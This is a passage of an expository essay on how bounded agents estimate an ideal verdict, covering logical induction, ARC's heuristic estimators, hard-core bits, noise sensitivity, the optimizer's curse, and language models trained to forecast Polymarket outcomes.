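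The price of every statement converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could make at least 20 cents on each swing by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and the limiting price of every provable statement is $1, so the reasoner is approaching a consistent set of opinions.

The prices also reflect patterns long before the theorem prover can confirm them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs, and nobody can prove the general rule. The statement "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but the only way to prove it may be to run the program. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth statement on day n still approaches $1, however far behind the theorem prover falls. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G.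 H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. If no efficient method can find a pattern, the prices approach the overall frequency of true statements. For example, if remote digits of π are as unpredictable as they look, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

The prices are also unbiased in the long run for any efficient way of selecting questions, such as taking all those priced above 70 cents, if an efficient program can work out each answer before the next selected question comes up. This means that the average difference between price and truth across the selected questions approaches zero.

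Without that feedback the guarantee is weaker. In one of the paper's examples, the statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each cluster are all true if a particular remote digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner can't do better than giving each statement a probability of 50%, but halfway through a cluster of a billion true statements its record will look badly calibrated. Here the theorem guarantees only that the average gap keeps returning towards zero.

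The result closest to West's martingale assumption concerns the reasoner's own future opinions. If X is the unknown quantity, then for any later day that the reasoner can efficiently name,

E_now[X] ≈ E_now[E_later[X]],

and the difference vanishes as the days go by. Roughly, if the reasoner could foresee that its estimate was going to rise, a trader could buy today and sell at the higher price later. The trader would collect that profit whether or not anyone ever found out the true value of X. So this theorem, unlike the one about unbiasedness with feedback, applies even to questions that nobody will ever settle. It also means that an agent's estimates can meet West's assumption and still be a long way from V*.

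### The missing rate

All these theorems are about what happens eventually. For any tolerance there is a day N after which the prices stay within it, but the definition puts no limit on N. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain what a reasoner believes on any given day. Someone could replace the first million years of prices with nonsense and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in that time.

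No program can calculate, for every statement and every degree of accuracy, how long the probability assigned to the statement will take to settle. With such a program, a computer could work out the limiting probabilities as precisely as it liked. It could then go through the statements of arithmetic one by one, adding either the statement or its negation to a list, and always choosing one that kept the probability of the whole list above zero. This would produce a consistent theory that settled every question in arithmetic and that a computer could list in full, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. The argument relies on statements that the axioms leave open, so it doesn't exclude calculating useful settling times for narrower kinds of question.

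Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. They say that it has poor convergence bounds, uses resources inefficiently, and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. The last limitation matters a good deal here, because West's stopping rule is a way of deciding whether to think further.

### Estimates that depend on arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks how a reasoner should estimate a quantity after doing only some of the relevant calculations. A *heuristic estimator* is a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess at the expression's value. The arguments can be any relevant computations and needn't amount to a proof. ARC studies such programs mainly because they might help people understand neural networks, but it also considers the mathematical question interesting in its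 own right.

ARC's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before calculating any of them, one would naturally estimate 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The second is 4, which brings it back to 90.

This example is simple enough to calculate R, the squared movement that West's agent expects from further thought. If each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, its variance is 8.25, so the total for twenty digits is 165. It is useful to compare the sum with a different question about the same digits, which is whether their total is even:

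| Digits worked out | Estimate of the total | R for the total | Probability that the total is even | R for that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 165 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 90.5 | 156.75 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 82 | 82.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 19 | 81.5 | 8.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 78 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The estimate of the total improves steadily. It started 12 too high, which is within the typical error of about 13 (the square root of 165). That error would still have caused a sign flip if the agent had been offered an $80 ticket paying $1 per unit of the total, because she would have expected to gain $10 but lost $2.

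The probability that the total is even stays at 50% until the last digit is known, because a single unknown digit is equally likely to make the total odd or even. Both columns of estimates are martingales. But an agent who judged R from her past changes of mind, as West suggests, would see that nineteen rounds of thinking had changed nothing. Just before her probability jumped to 100%, she would conclude that it had settled.

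ARC's *principle of unpredictable errors* is that an estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own mistakes. One version, iterated estimation, resembles the martingale property. When a program has processed only some of the arguments, its current estimate should equal its prediction of the estimate it would give after processing all of them. A second version, error orthogonality, is that the program's estimates of other quantities should not help it predict the error. West's calculation needs something like this, because adding up the squared steps works only if each change in the estimate is uncorrelated with earlier changes.

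Neither version has led ARC to a good estimator. A program could cheat to satisfy iterated estimation by recognising requests to predict its own later answer and repeating its current one. Both properties also concern the program's predictions about itself, so they provide little guidance on how it should answer a simple question.

ARC therefore tried an objective version, which it calls accuracy. An estimator is accurate if its errors, over a specified distribution of problems, are uncorrelated with each of a chosen set of predictors. Suppose the unknown quantity is 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers that average zero. An estimate of 3b is right on average, but it is too low whenever a is positive, so anyone who knows a can improve it. If a is one of the chosen predictors, an accurate estimator would already account for the 2a term.

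Finding the best way to combine several predictors can be too hard to compute, even when each one is easy to compute. One of ARC's test problems is to estimate the average product of a set of correlated random numbers that follow bell curves centred on zero. The exact answer is a sum with one term for every way of pairing the numbers. Ten numbers give 945 terms, and twenty give about 655 million. Some partial sums are easy to calculate despite having an enormous number of terms, so they make natural predictors. But ARC proved that a program that could always find the best weights for combining two of them by linear regression could also solve 3SAT, a standard logic problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. ARC doesn't know whether an efficient program could find the weights approximately, although the most obvious methods fail.

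ARC met a different difficulty in a second test problem, estimating the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. ARC considered three rough estimates of it, based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. For tables of random numbers, the best weighted combination adds the first two and subtracts some of the third. For a two-by-two table with a single 1 and three 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the grand-total estimate is 1/8, so the combination is negative, although a table without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the grand-total estimate would avoid this. ARC finds that formula reasonable, but it isn't accurate in the required sense over any natural distribution of tables.

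Because of these problems, ARC rejected accuracy as the way to formalize its principle, and it has not found a satisfactory replacement. So for a reasoner that has done a fixed, limited amount of computation, the martingale property is still a goal that nobody has stated properly or proved achievable.

### Choices as well as beliefs

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts with an agent's choice between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, she should calculate the digit and choose the second payment if it is 1. If she has no hope of calculating it, the sensible choice is 0.6.

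The theory covers an agent who faces a long sequence of such decisions. Each time, she picks an option, estimates its reward, and then sees the actual reward. She also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended option with a predicted reward. To count as rational, she must meet two conditions. First, she must not overestimate her rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis's predicted reward keeps exceeding her own estimate, she must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. She may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of its predictions.

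For example, suppose she repeatedly chooses between an unpredictable digit of π and a certain payment x that changes each time. One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and promises exactly x. She always receives what it promises when she follows it, so eventually she can't reject it, and her estimates must be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. The digits average more than that, so her estimates must eventually be at least about ½ as well. Since she can't keep overestimating, she must earn the larger of x and ½ on average. If she can't predict the digits, she can do that only by taking the digit when x is below ½ and the certain payment when it is above.

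The agent has learned to choose well without predicting any digit. This is the miners case again, except that the agent is limited by computation instead of missing facts. When x is 0.6, an observer who knew the digit would prefer the 0.6 only half the time, but the agent is right to take it every time.

The result depends on her seeing the reward after each choice, because an agent who never finds out how much good her actions did can't test the hypotheses that predict higher rewards. As with logical induction, she is guaranteed to behave well only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a rational agent need not bet sensibly on the digits of π from the start. They add that there can't be a theory of how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

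### Verdicts that no efficient agent can guess

So far the difficulty has been how long an agent must wait for good estimates, but for some questions no practical wait is long enough. Cryptographers rely on *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but that no efficient program can reverse, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much everyday security depends on their existence.

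Suppose someone chooses a secret string x of a thousand random 0s and 1s and publishes f(x), where f is a one-way function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. She also publishes a second random string, r. Let b be 1 if the number of positions where x and r both have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. For example, 1011 and 0110 share a single 1, in the third position, so b would be 1. The published strings determine x, and therefore b. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that any efficient program that guessed b noticeably better than chance could be turned into an efficient program that recovered x, which cannot exist because f is one-way. Cryptographers call b a *hard-core bit*.

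If the observer prefers A to B by one unit when b is 1, and B to A by one unit when b is 0, then the agent has all the facts that determine V* but still can't predict its sign. An estimate of zero is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her choose between A and B. The estimate would help if she had a third option that was certain to be nearly as good as the better of the two, because she would then know to take it.

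MacFie shows that if we judge an agent by her worst result, 50% is also the safest answer to any yes-or-no problem she can't solve exactly. Under squared-error scoring, answering 50% always gives a penalty of 0.25. To do better on every question, she would have to give the correct answer a probability above 50% each time, and then she could solve the problem by rounding. MacFie therefore prefers to judge a method by its average score over the questions that come up in practice. That is a fairer test for most purposes, but it doesn't help with hard-core bits, which efficient methods can't guess much better than chance even on average.

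Someone has to build a hard-core bit deliberately, and there is no particular reason to think that the weather or the effects of a charity are hard to predict for the same reason. The example refutes only the general claim that anyone with all the facts can form a useful estimate if she reasons well enough. It also shows that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. If someone told the agent x, she could quickly confirm it by calculating f(x). Proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a limited judge use a similar difference.

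### A rule that defeats its predictor

Another limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about cryptography. Suppose a program P predicts the verdict of any rule of judgement on any act, and always gives an answer. We can then write a rule that runs P to predict its own verdict on an act, and returns the opposite. The rule is well defined because a program can refer to its own text by a standard technique. If P predicts a number v rather than approval or condemnation, the rule can return −1 when v is positive and +1 otherwise. P is wrong about this rule every time, and since P could be any program, no computable predictor works for every rule.

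This is a *diagonal argument*, the kind Alan Turing used to show that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It doesn't show that any one rule is unpredictable for everybody, because a program with a little more computing time could run P and reverse its answer. There would still be another rule that the new program couldn't predict.

Giving probabilities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of statements of the form "the price of this statement on day n will be below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the statement is true, so traders buy. Otherwise it is false, so they sell. In a logical inductor, the price approaches 80 cents and stays so close to it that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below. They compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner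 asking how confident you are that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will be less than 80% confident of this very claim. The reasoner ends up with a sensible probability but still can't tell whether any particular statement in the series is true.

An ideal observer judging when to plant maize has no reason to consult the farmer's prediction and contradict it. The diagonal argument matters more when the consequences of an act depend on what others expect the agent to do. Oesterheld and colleagues mention games in which each player reasons about the other, and one may want to prove the other wrong. In their simplest version, an agent chooses between a certain payment of ½ and a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program takes the certain payment, and nothing if it takes the box.

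Whether the agent takes the box or the ½, an observer who sees what is in the box will say that she should have chosen the other. If she knew the verdict in advance and acted on it, the verdict would change. An agent who meets the theory's conditions learns to take the ½ and to expect ½, which is the most she can get. She learns this by tracking what she earns, without trying to match the observer's verdict.

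### The martingale assumption at a finite time

West's calculation assumes that an agent can't predict the direction of her next change of mind and that her successive changes are uncorrelated. It also treats the point where her thinking ends as V* and requires a figure for R. The theorems support these assumptions to different degrees.

They give good support to the first, as an ideal. A logical inductor's expectation of its future estimates approaches its present one, and it does so without anyone revealing the right answers. They support the second in much the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of the result in which the unknown quantity is multiplied by a weight that depends on later prices. If we use the later estimate itself as the weight, we get

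E_now[X × E_later[X]] ≈ E_now[E_later[X]²],

which says that the later estimate will not be correlated with its own error. That is roughly what West needs in order to add up the squared steps. Both results hold only in the limit, however, and ARC's attempts to state them for a reasoner with a definite amount of work behind it have so far failed.

The third assumption is less secure. If V* is the result of a finite calculation, a logical inductor's estimate eventually reaches it, but a real agent stops thinking when she has to act. Suppose she will only have time to work out nineteen of the twenty digits. She will be right to expect no further change in her probability that the total is even, but she will still have a 50% chance of guessing wrong. If she measures R by the changes of mind she expects to have, she leaves out the effect of calculations she will never do. To include that effect,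 she has to estimate it without doing the calculations.

She can't work out from any of the theorems what R is or how quickly it falls. West expects it to fall fairly fast because people tend to find the large considerations first. That may be true of many practical questions, and R falls almost as fast for the sum of the digits, but the evidence has to come from experience with questions of the same kind.

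A bounded agent can check her estimates for drift at a finite time without being told V*. If she writes them down on Monday and again on Friday, and finds over many decisions that they usually come down, she should lower her Monday estimates in future. The farmer could do this with her planting plans every spring, even if she never learned what would have happened had she waited. This would remove the error that a bookmaker could exploit, but she still would not know how much her estimates would change if she could keep thinking past Friday.

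## How estimates behave when data are missing

An agent with unlimited computing power may still fail to predict the full-facts verdict, because she hasn't seen every fact it depends on. She can work out the best estimate possible from the facts she has seen. Its accuracy depends partly on how much she has seen, but often more on how the observer combines the facts into a verdict.

### Majorities and odd numbers

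Suppose V* depends on many independent yes-or-no facts, each as likely to favour action A as action B. The agent sees a random share s of them, and the observer sees them all. Under one rule, the observer prefers the action that more facts favour. Under another, it prefers A if the number of facts favouring A is even, and B if the number is odd.

To find out how often the agent can predict a majority verdict, count each fact as +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. Let S be the total of the facts she sees and U the total of the hidden ones, so the observer prefers A when S + U is positive. S gives her no information about U, so her best prediction is the sign of S. With n facts, S has a variance of sn and U a variance of (1 − s)n. When n is large, both totals closely follow bell curves. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives two independent quantities on the same scale, G and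 H, and

(S + U)/√n = √s × G + √(1 − s) × H.

Now treat G and H as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The agent predicts A when the point falls in the half of the sheet where G is positive. The observer prefers A when the right-hand side of the equation is positive, which happens in another half of the sheet, turned from the first through an angle whose cosine is √s. Agent and observer disagree only in two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. The chance of a wrong prediction is therefore the angle divided by 180 degrees, or by π if we measure it in radians:

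P(correct) = 1 − arccos(√s)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π.

If she sees a quarter of the facts, √s is ½, the angle is 60 degrees, and she is wrong one time in three. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of lecture notes, proves Sheppard's formula with the same geometric argument. *Gaussian bounds for noise correlation of functions* (Mossel, 2009) applies the result to a pollster who samples a random share of the voters to predict an election.

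Under the odd-or-even rule, a single unknown fact is equally likely to make the count odd or even, as with the sum of twenty digits. The agent therefore has a 50% chance of being right until she has seen every fact.

Mossel also considers a rule under which one particular fact decides everything. The agent then knows the verdict if she happens to see that fact and otherwise has to guess, so she is right with probability (1 + s)/2. Mossel gives formulas but not the following percentages, which come from putting values of s into them:

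| Share of facts seen | Majority decides | One fact decides | Odd or even count decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 25% | 67% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 50% |

For a large class of rules, an agent can't do much better than the accuracies in the majority column. A fact's *influence* is the chance that changing it alone would change the verdict. Mossel proves that if a rule favours A and B equally often and every fact has a small enough influence, a random sample can't predict the verdict appreciably better than it predicts a majority. For these rules, an agent who sees a random 1% of the facts can't expect to be right much more than 53% of the time.

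Being right 53% of the time is more useful than it sounds if V* is the margin itself and not just its sign, because the agent's mistakes tend to come when the margin is small. The average size of a bell-curve quantity is proportional to its standard deviation, so an agent who always follows the sign of S gains an amount proportional to √(sn) on average, while the observer would gain an amount proportional to √n. The agent therefore gets √s of the observer's gain, which is a tenth with 1% of the facts and half with a quarter of them.

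She can also tell which of her predictions to trust. If she has seen 90% of the facts in a majority vote, the formula for (S + U)/√n implies that she will be more than 99% sure of the verdict about 44% of the time. But she will rarely be completely sure. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, 2008) proves the "It Ain't Over Till It's Over" conjecture, which says that when every fact has little influence on the verdict, revealing a random share of the facts, even a large one, usually leaves the verdict at least slightly undecided.

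### Noise sensitivity

Entries in a record can be wrong as well as missing. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (2000), in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions And Applications to Percolation*, study how well one can predict an event from a record in which a small percentage of the entries are random errors. An event is *noise sensitive* if any fixed percentage of errors, however small, makes the record almost useless for predicting it once there are enough entries. It is *noise stable* if a small enough percentage of errors rarely changes the answer, however many entries there are. Garban and Steif (2011) explain in *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation* that a verdict decided by the majority of entries is stable, while one that depends on whether a count is odd or even is sensitive.

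For a numerical comparison, let each entry in the agent's record be wrong with a probability of 1%. Sheppard's formula implies that a majority of the entries will agree with the true majority about 94% of the time. An odd-or-even verdict comes out right only if the number of errors is even, which has a probability of

1/2 + 1/2 × (0.98)ⁿ.

With 100 facts this is 57%, and with 1,000 it is indistinguishable from 50%.

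Benjamini and colleagues prove that all *weighted majorities* are stable too. In a weighted majority, each fact adds its own fixed amount for or against A, and the verdict depends on whether the total passes a threshold. An observer who adds up independent benefits and harms uses such a rule, so scattered errors do limited damage, even if some benefits are much larger than others.

They also say, however, that majorities are unusual in being stable and that many natural events are sensitive. Their main example is a rectangular grid in which each link between neighbouring points is open or closed with equal probability, and the event is that an unbroken path of open links joins the left side to the right. For a rectangle of suitable proportions, the chance of such a path is exactly one half. If the grid is large enough, someone whose map has 1% of the links wrong will nearly always have to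 put the chance of a path at close to 50%.

The method also covers missing facts. By its measure, hiding 19% of the links does the same damage as misreporting 5% of them. This equivalence follows from the paper's formula, though the paper doesn't give these percentages. An otherwise accurate map that left out 1% of the links would also be nearly useless for a large enough grid.

A verdict can be sensitive to errors in the agent's record even if every step in reaching it is a majority vote. Garban and Steif describe a rule that sorts the facts into groups of three, takes the majority in each group, sorts the results into threes, and continues until one result remains. Let ρ be twice the chance that a result calculated from the agent's record is correct, minus one. Each round of voting changes ρ to (3ρ + ρ³)/4. If 1% of the entries are wrong, ρ starts at 0.98 and falls to about 0.47 after ten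 rounds, which would require 59,049 facts. The agent would then get the final verdict right about 74% of the time, compared with 94% if the same facts went into a single majority vote.

The effects of an act may depend sensitively on the facts, so an impartial observer's verdict may be unstable even though it adds those effects up. Whether a delay of a few seconds changes who is conceived that night probably resembles the odd-or-even rule more than an election. An agent who can't predict such an effect should use its average value in her estimate and decide based on everything else. In the examples so far, that average has been zero because the hidden facts were fair and independent of the visible ones.

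### Hidden effects that depend on visible ones

Let S now stand for the total visible effects of choosing A instead of B, and U for the total hidden effects. The agent's best estimate of V* is

v = S + E[U given S].

The "cancelling out" defence of best guesses amounts to the claim that the second term is zero. But if hidden effects tend to be −1.5 times the visible ones, then

v = S − 1.5S = −0.5S.

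The action that looks better is now worse on average, and the better it looks, the worse it is likely to be.

The campaign against beef could visibly reduce the number of days that cattle spend in factory farms while less visibly causing people to switch to smaller animals. Suppose, using invented figures, that it spares cattle 1,000 days but adds 1,500 days for chickens. If a day counts the same for both, the campaign makes things worse by 500 days, and one twice as successful at reducing beef consumption would make them worse by 1,000. A campaigner who kept careful records but counted only cattle would have good evidence of her success and would wrongly conclude that she was helping.

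For the estimate to reverse, hidden effects don't have to track visible ones closely. If the average relation between them is a straight line through zero, then E[U given S] = kS, where

k = (correlation between S and U) × (standard deviation of U ÷ standard deviation of S).

The estimate reverses whenever k is below −1. A correlation of −0.5 is enough if hidden effects vary three times as much as visible ones, because k is then −1.5. If they vary a hundred times as much, as they might for an act whose effects go on for centuries, the correlation can be so weak that nobody would notice it:

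| Correlation between S and U | k | Best estimate of V* |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +1 | 2S |
| 0 | 0 | S |
| −0.01 | −1 | 0 |
| −0.02 | −2 | −S |

Measuring a correlation this small to within about 0.01 would require knowing the total effects of roughly 40,000 comparable acts, and nobody knows the total effects of even one. If the agent can't rule out any row of the table, she can't say which action has the higher expected value, so the table's invented numbers illustrate what Greaves called complex cluelessness.

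Sometimes an agent can work out part of k without such data. The campaigner doesn't need thousands of earlier campaigns to see that people who stop eating beef will eat something else. From what she knows about diets, she can infer the likely direction of one hidden effect and perhaps its rough size. She would then move that effect from U to S and ask the same question about what remained. If people find the large considerations first, as West expects, what remains in U will keep getting smaller, which is somewhat reassuring. But if the remaining effects vary much more than the ones she has found, she still needs to know whether the correlation is nearer to zero or to −0.02.

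Even if visible and hidden effects were uncorrelated, the verdict would be hard to predict. If both were normally distributed and the hidden effects had a hundred times the standard deviation of the visible ones, the agent would predict the sign of V* correctly only 50.3% of the time. It would still be right to follow S, just as someone predicting a majority vote is right to follow a small sample of the votes.

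### A square in the Game of Life

Dickens proposes to study such questions in a toy universe where people could prove theorems. He chooses John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some patterns, called spaceships, travel across the grid.

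In Dickens's version, the agent sees an M×M square inside an N×N grid. The grid's utility is the number of horizontal heavyweight spaceships minus the number of vertical ones. He conjectures that if the cells outside the square are random, the agent can predict better than chance whether the grid's utility is positive or negative.

If the count takes place immediately, this is easy to show. Put the visible square in the middle of the grid. Let D be the surplus of horizontal ships inside it and U the surplus outside. Turning the outer region through 90 degrees makes every horizontal ship vertical and every vertical ship horizontal. When each outer cell is alive or dead at random, the turned arrangement is exactly as probable as the original, so any surplus is as likely to be vertical as horizontal. If D is positive, then

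P(D + U > 0) − P(D + U < 0) = P(−D < U ≤ D).

The right-hand side is above zero because U might be zero. So the total is more likely to be positive than negative, and the agent should predict the sign she sees. A few ships may lie across the edge of the square, but with unlimited computation she can account for them by calculating their probabilities.

When both regions are random and large enough to contain many ships, this case is the same as the majority example. She sees a share s = M²/N² of the grid, so √s is M/N. If her square is one tenth as wide as the grid, she can predict the sign about 53% of the time.

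Predicting the count after the game has run for a while is harder. Each cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so unseen cells can affect only the outermost ring of the visible square in the first step and one more ring in each later step. After t steps, the visible cells are certain to determine only the central (M − 2t)×(M − 2t) square. If M is 1,000, that region covers 64% of the original square after 100 steps, 25% after 250 and none of it after 500.

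The visible cells may still influence what happens outside the shrinking region. An agent with unlimited computing power could run the game from every possible arrangement of the outer cells and count how often each sign came up. She would do better than chance overall unless the two signs came up equally often for every possible visible square, which would be a remarkable coincidence. So the conjecture is probably true at later times too, but her advantage could be extremely small.

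There are two reasons to expect it to shrink. First, Runestone Academy's *Conway's Conjecture* describes patterns called guns, which keep producing spaceships as long as nothing disturbs them. One gun in the unseen region could outweigh all the spaceships in the visible region, and the verdict would then depend largely on a gun the agent can't see. Second, a commenter in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* says that no known structure in the game is robust, and that surroundings with half their cells alive would overwhelm any region without a large safety margin. If that informal judgement is right, most of the spaceships the agent can see will soon run into debris.

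The larger problem is that Dickens first says the agent knows nothing about the outer cells, then makes them random for the conjecture. These conditions are very different, because someone who knows that each cell is alive or dead at random also knows that the surroundings favour neither direction and are independent of what she can see. The proof for an immediate count relied on this symmetry.

DiGiovanni denies that the unknown effects of real actions have such a symmetry. To represent his view in the game, we could let some unknown process fill the outer cells. For each surplus horizontal ship in the visible square, the process might tend to add 1.5 vertical ships, or it might tend to add one more horizontal ship. An agent who saw a surplus of six horizontal ships would then estimate the total surplus at −3 under the first possibility and +12 under the second. Knowing Conway's rules perfectly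 would not help her choose between them. Dickens offers the game only to illustrate how someone might formalise the problem, and it does that well. A proof of his conjecture would show that partial information is useful when the unseen part of the world is symmetric, which DiGiovanni could accept.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Most agents compare several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option's estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate on its own is as likely to be too high as too low, because an overestimated option is more likely to come first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied how far the chosen option can fall short of its estimate.

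Their simplest case has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the agent can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment is smaller if the options really differ, since the best one then usually wins on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the paper, give these figures after finding an error in their original simulation:

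| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had put the disappointment at 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the correct figure.

An agent usually doesn't know how far apart the true values are, so it is more realistic to treat them as random too. Take two options whose true values and errors are all independent and follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, so its variance is 2. The higher of two numbers a and b is

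(a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

The first term averages zero. The difference a − b has a variance of 4, so its standard deviation is 2. The average absolute value of a normally distributed quantity with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so |a − b| averages about 1.60. The second term is half of that, so the winner's estimated value averages about 0.80.

True values and errors have the same spread, so on average half of the winner's apparent value is error, and its true value is 0.40. The bias grows with the number of options. The best-looking of ten options appears to be worth 2.18 but is worth 1.09, and the best-looking of a hundred appears to be worth 3.55 but is worth 1.77.

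Choosing the highest estimate is still the right policy in this example. An agent who chose at random would average zero, and one who knew the true values would average 0.56. Her only mistake is expecting too much from the winner, but she could overpay if she has to decide whether it is worth a price of 0.60. Her expectation also violates West's martingale assumption, because she could have foreseen that her estimate of the winner would fall as she learned more.

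Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the bell-curve case, the agent moves each estimate part of the way back towards the average for options of that kind:

corrected estimate = average + w × (estimate − average),

w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors).

In the two-option example w is ½, so the winner's corrected estimate averages 0.40, which is what the winner is worth. The correction has the same form as the rule for hidden effects, with k equal to −0.5. The agent can't see the error in her estimate, and that error tends to offset part of what she can see. When k is between −1 and 0 she should shrink her estimate, and when k is below −1 she should reverse its sign.

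If some estimates are more reliable than others, shrinking can also change the ranking. Suppose the true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A well-studied charity has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of ¼, and a speculative one has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the corrected estimates are 1.6 and 0.6, and the well-studied charity now ranks higher.

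All this requires the agent to know three things that it can't learn from the estimates alone: the average true value, how much true values vary, and how much the errors vary. The average can change the sign of the corrected estimate. If projects of a certain kind do one unit of harm on average and w is ½, an estimate of +0.5 becomes −1 + ½ × 1.5 = −0.25. So two agents who disagree about whether ambitious projects tend to do more good or harm will still disagree after correcting their estimates.

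She can sometimes learn the two variances by looking at many options together. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that looks back on Smith and Winkler's paper, notes that the paper and a similar article published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of the true values from the whole group of options and uses it to correct each estimate. For example, if two analysts independently assess the same hundred projects, a statistician can estimate how much of the variation is real from how much their estimates rise and fall together, without seeing any true values.

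This works only if the analysts make different mistakes. Suppose half of the error variance in the two-option example comes from something both analysts overlooked. Their estimates will agree more than they should, and the agent will conclude that three quarters of the variation is real when only half is. If she relies on one analyst's estimates and uses the other's only as a check, she will multiply the winning option's estimate by 0.75 and expect the option to be worth 0.60, although it is still worth 0.40. Adding more analysts who overlooked the same thing would make her more confident in the wrong figure.

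## Learning from verdicts that arrive later

To correct her estimates of her options, an agent has to know how good such options usually are and how large her errors tend to be. She can learn both if she eventually receives the verdicts on her past choices. The farmer knows by June whether a killing frost came, so she can work out how much she gained or lost by planting early and compare that with what she expected in April.

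Developers train some AI systems in the same way. The system makes a prediction or takes an action, and the developers wait for the consequences or simulate them. A judge who has seen more than the system had at the time then supplies a *hindsight label*, such as the correct answer or a rating. A training program uses the label to adjust the system to do better on similar cases.

Labels from a judge with more facts can teach an agent to reason well from fewer. If the training penalises her by the squared gap between her estimate v and the verdict V*, her average penalty over cases that look the same to her is

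E[(V* − v)²] = variance of V* + (E[V*] − v)².

She cannot reduce the variance, but she can remove the second term by setting v to the average verdict. After dry Marches, each of the farmer's labels is either +$6,000 or −$14,000, and the estimate with the smallest penalty is their average, −$2,000. She has learned to predict the full-reasoning verdict even though every label was a full-facts verdict.

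Frost is a convenient case because she can evaluate both options once she knows the weather. But someone who accepts one of two jobs learns only how that job went. Forecasting questions mostly avoid this problem because the forecaster learns the answer whatever the forecast was.

### Forecasters trained on outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They began with 10,000 questions whose answers they knew. For each one, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model the question and news headlines from before that date. The model wrote its reasoning and a probability. Its penalty was the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average penalty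 is the Brier score, where lower is better.

The model saw each question only once, in order of date, because on a second pass it would have learned the answers themselves. The researchers later enlarged the training set to roughly 100,000 questions, most of them machine-written. They tested the result on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved:

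| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's much larger o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. In simulated bets on every question, the trained model made $52 on stakes of $433, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the trained model's profit came from questions with market prices between 40% and 60%. When market prices were far from 50%, betting against the market did no better than chance.

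How a training program uses the outcome also matters. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, describes training on pairs of forecasts ranked by how close they came to the outcome. If an event didn't happen, a forecast of 5% ranked above one of 10%. Such rankings can encourage overconfidence. When the true chance is 10%, the 5% forecast ranks higher nine times out of ten, even though its average Brier penalty is higher (0.0925, compared with 0.0900 for the 10% forecast). The ranking ignores how much worse the 5% forecast does when the event happens.

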